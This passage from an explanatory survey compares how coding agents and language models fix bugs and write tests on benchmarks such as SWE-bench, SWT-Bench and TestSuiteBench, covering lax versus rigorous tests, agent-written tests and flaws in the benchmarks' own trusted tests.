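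Models also have difficulty writing correct tests for long programs. Huang and colleagues repeated their experiment with faulty functions on 993 real bugs. They took 493 from BugsInPy, a collection from 17 Python programs, and 500 from SWE-bench, which draws on 12 open-source Python projects. For most of the bugs, the models wrote no correct tests. The researchers attributed this to the length of the code, which averaged more than 13,000 tokens in BugsInPy, and kept only the 41 bugs for which at least one test was correct.

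For those 41 bugs, the models saw either the repaired code or the faulty code, without any description. With the repaired code, 19.3% of the test suites were entirely correct, compared with 13.7% with the faulty code. For individual tests, the figures were 23.9% and 17.5%. The difference is in the same direction as for short functions, but three of the 11 models produced nearly all of the gap in whole suites. For each of the other eight, the difference was at most one bug.

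None of these percentages is a good estimate for ordinary projects today. Leaving out the bugs with no correct tests made the models look better, but the models date from 2024 or earlier and could not run the code or look around the project.

### Fixing a bug and reproducing it

Current systems can do both. A *coding agent* is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code over many steps. In SWE-bench, an agent receives a copy of a project and an *issue*, usually a user's report of a bug. The agent's fix counts as correct if it passes the tests for that issue and breaks none of the project's other tests. The most common version, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 issues that people screened for quality.

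*SWT-Bench* (2024) uses the same issues, but the agent has to write a test that reproduces the bug instead of fixing it. The test succeeds if it fails on the faulty code and passes once the developers' fix is in place, a criterion called *fail-to-pass*. TDD-Bench Verified also requires tests to be written before the issue is resolved.

An agent can check the first half of the criterion itself. *DPIAgent* (2026) reproduces the instructions for one common agent, which include confirming that its tests fail before submitting them. Checking the second half requires a correct fix, which the agent doesn't have.

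*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) compares the two tasks on 433 issues that belong to both benchmarks, using the open-source coding agent OpenHands with the model GPT-5-mini. The agent succeeded on 58.7% of the issues when it only had to fix them and 60.5% when it only had to write the test, a difference of about eight issues. When it did both in one run, its success rate rose to 61.7% for fixes and 72.3% for tests.

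Stronger models give a similar picture. The systems in this table all write a fix and a test together, on the same 433 issues.

| System | GPT-5.4, fixes | GPT-5.4, tests | Claude Opus 4.5, fixes | Claude Opus 4.5, tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 70.0% | 75.3% | 70.8% | 71.5% |
| InfCode | 73.2% | 76.6% | 74.4% | 71.3% |
| Agent-CoEvo | 73.5% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 71.8% |
| CoHarden | 76.2% | 76.7% | 78.7% | 79.0% |

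Tests score higher than code in six of the eight pairs, by at most 5.3 points. Which task scores higher depends on both the system and the model.

Models differ more in testing than in fixing issues. In January 2026, OpenHands (2026) began ranking models on both tasks, using the same agent software for each model. Three months later, *The OpenHands Index* (Michelini and Neubig) reported that many models did well at fixing issues, while Claude was far ahead of the rest at testing.

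### Why the two scores are not equivalent

A fix has to pass every trusted test, while a fail-to-pass test only has to fail on the buggy code and pass on the corrected code. Such a test can also pass on a wrong fix.

*Beyond Fail-to-Pass* gives an example from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A bug left out the brackets around some denominators, which changed the meaning of the printed formula. One generated test compared the output with the exact correct text, while another checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text. Both tests fail on the buggy code and pass on the correct fix, so both meet the fail-to-pass criterion. But the second test also accepted a wrong fix that simplified the formula before printing it and left the faulty check in the code.

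To see how much this matters, the researchers collected 1,104 successful tests from four systems. They had a model write plausible but wrong versions of the developers' fixes, then measured the share of these that each generated test accepted but the trusted test rejected. They called a test "lax" if this share was about 20% or more, and "rigorous" otherwise. They then gave each test to OpenHands, running GPT-5-mini, to guide its work on the fix.

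| Test given to the agent | Number of tests | Solved without the test | Solved with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Rejects the developers' fix | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

All of the benefit came from the rigorous tests. The researchers split the tests at the median, so the table doesn't show what share of tests is too weak. It does show that a test can reproduce a bug without helping to fix it. *ExecCritic* (2026) likewise found on SWE-bench Verified that strong tests improved existing agents' fixes, while weak ones could make them worse.

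The scores for fixing and testing are nearly equal, but the fixes had to meet a stricter standard than the tests. Scoring the tests more strictly would lower their scores, as it did when researchers scored whole test suites for short problems.

### Testing a whole application

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compares programs and tests written by the newest models for whole applications. There is no such comparison for short contest problems. Coding agents worked from the written specifications of 165 command-line applications, and the median specification was about 5,600 words long. From each specification, an agent wrote the application in one run and a test suite for it in another.

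The researchers ran the agents' programs against a median of 679 trusted tests per application. They ran the agents' tests on the real application to see which were valid, then ran the valid ones on an average of 74 faulty versions of that application, each of which broke one requirement.

| Model | Trusted tests its programs passed | Its tests that were valid | Faulty versions its tests caught |
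|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.8% | 96.1% | 55.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | 94.3% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.2% | 88.2% | 37.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.9% | 94.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 66.8% | 78.1% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4% | 74.1% | 19.3% |

When tests are counted individually, all six models wrote correct tests more often than their programs passed trusted tests. But their tests missed many faults, and Egashira and colleagues conclude that agents "can build software they cannot verify".

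The last column is a strict measure, though, because the researchers designed the faults to be narrow, and 73% of the faulty versions fail exactly one trusted test. A suite that misses 45% of these faults would probably miss a smaller share of ordinary bugs. The score for programs is generous, because a program that passes 92.7% of 679 tests still fails about 50 of them.

The most informative result comes from an extra experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol could run the real application while it wrote the tests, and so look up any expected output. The share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. The tests missed faults mainly because of what they tried, rather than because of the wrong expected outputs that were the main weakness of generated tests for short functions.

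One of the applications, ast-grep, searches code for a pattern and accepts several files at once. A faulty version ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault with a test that used two files, while Sol's test used only one. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the trusted suites contain, and Opus about 9% fewer. Sol caught 31.3% of the faults at its lowest reasoning setting and 46.5% at its highest.

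Expected outputs could still be too loose. Another faulty version of ast-grep produced a script for the wrong command shell. Opus wrote a test that requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned some commands, so the faulty version passed.

Using more than one model added little protection. Opus alone caught 54% of all the faulty versions, and Opus, Sol and Gemini together caught 59%. If their misses were unrelated, the three would have caught about 82%, so they often missed the same faults. Some of this overlap must come from faults that are hard for any test writer to find.

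These specifications were far clearer than most real ones. A coding agent had derived them from the trusted tests and revised them whenever a trial program or test failed because of unclear wording. For 30 applications that their developers had documented extensively, the researchers gave Sol that documentation instead. The share of faults it caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%, partly because it wrote 40% fewer tests. Sol wasn't asked to write programs from the same documentation, so the result doesn't show whether vague requirements harm tests more than code.

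### Agents that test their own fixes

Agents often write tests while they work on an issue, whether or not anyone asks for them. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examined this behavior in six models on SWE-bench Verified, using a simple command-line agent. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote test files for 83.6% of the issues and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%.

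Differences between models could hide a benefit, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four of them.

| Model and new instruction | Solved before (of 500) | Solved after | Change in text read per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner, write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

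None of the changes in the number of solved issues is statistically significant. But each model had only one run per issue under each instruction, and the results are compatible with anything from a 6.4-point loss to a 1.2-point gain for Kimi. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because it solved 27 new issues and no longer solved 27 others.

Agents that wrote no test files could still run the project's existing tests, so the experiment doesn't show that testing is useless. Many of the files that agents did write were also not tests in the usual sense. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly used its files to see what the code did. On issues it solved, they contained an average of 20 statements that printed a value and five that checked one.

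Shared errors are a likely reason why an agent's own tests make so little difference when a rigorous test from another system helps by 8.5 points. In *Beyond Fail-to-Pass*, when OpenHands wrote a fix and a test in the same run, both were wrong on 19.9% of the issues, compared with the 10.6% expected if the errors were unrelated. On another 80 issues, the test met the fail-to-pass criterion but also accepted the agent's wrong fix, so the agent stopped too early.

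CoHarden, the system that the same researchers built, tries to prevent both problems:

1. The agent writes a test that reproduces the visible failure, and may not edit the project's code yet.
2. It writes a fix and revises the test to go with it.
3. A model makes up to 12 plausible but wrong versions of the fix.
4. CoHarden runs these on the new test and on the previous one. If the new test accepts too many that the previous one rejected, the agent revises the test and the fix again, for up to five rounds.

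The researchers also removed steps to see which ones mattered, with GPT-5-mini as the model.

| Version | Fixes | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fix and test written together | 61.4% | 72.7% |
| Test first, no later rounds | 61.0% | 82.6% |
| Later rounds, but no test first | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| CoHarden | 69.4% | 78.9% |

Writing the test first raised the score for tests by about ten points but did not increase the number of correct fixes. The later rounds helped little when the test and the fix had been written together, perhaps because both already contained the same misunderstanding. Only combining test-first writing with the later rounds improved the fixes much, and it cost $0.84 per issue instead of $0.56. Extra attempts alone don't explain the gain, since five rounds of ordinary self-revision reached only 63.8%.

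### Choosing among finished fixes

Another use of tests is to choose which fixes to submit. *SWT-Bench* kept a fix only if it made one of the agent's own failing tests pass. This doubled the precision, the share of kept fixes that were correct. Precision does not count the correct fixes that were discarded, so the filter suits someone who would rather have no fix than a wrong one.

A system that must submit one fix per issue also needs a way to choose among the fixes that pass its tests. A trained judge is useful here because several fixes may pass a lax test, and the system would otherwise have to pick one at random. That may be why combining tests with a trained judge worked better than either alone in *R2E-Gym*.

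### Errors in the benchmarks' own tests

As with HumanEval, the trusted tests and solutions behind these scores can be wrong. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* cites several studies of weak tests in SWE-bench. One of them, SWE-ABS, found that weak tests had inflated agents' success rates.

A weak trusted test can accept wrong fixes, and it can also cause a good generated test to lower an agent's score. If the agent's own test correctly rejects a fix that the benchmark would have accepted, the agent loses credit for an issue that would have counted as solved.

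If the developers' fix is incomplete, a correct test may fail on it, which lowers the score for test writing. Both errors raise scores for fixing relative to testing, while the lenient fail-to-pass criterion does the opposite. It is unclear how far these effects cancel out.

TestSuiteBench has a related problem, although a coding agent rather than people wrote most of its trusted tests. The agent built on each project's existing tests and observed what the finished application did. Egashira and colleagues removed tests that needed the internet, used too many resources or gave different results when repeated. They also corrected 34 cases by hand, including some tests that expected the application to crash at a particular line. The specifications and trusted tests may still reflect less obvious bugs in the applications, in which case a generated test that expects the sensible behaviour would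 count as invalid.
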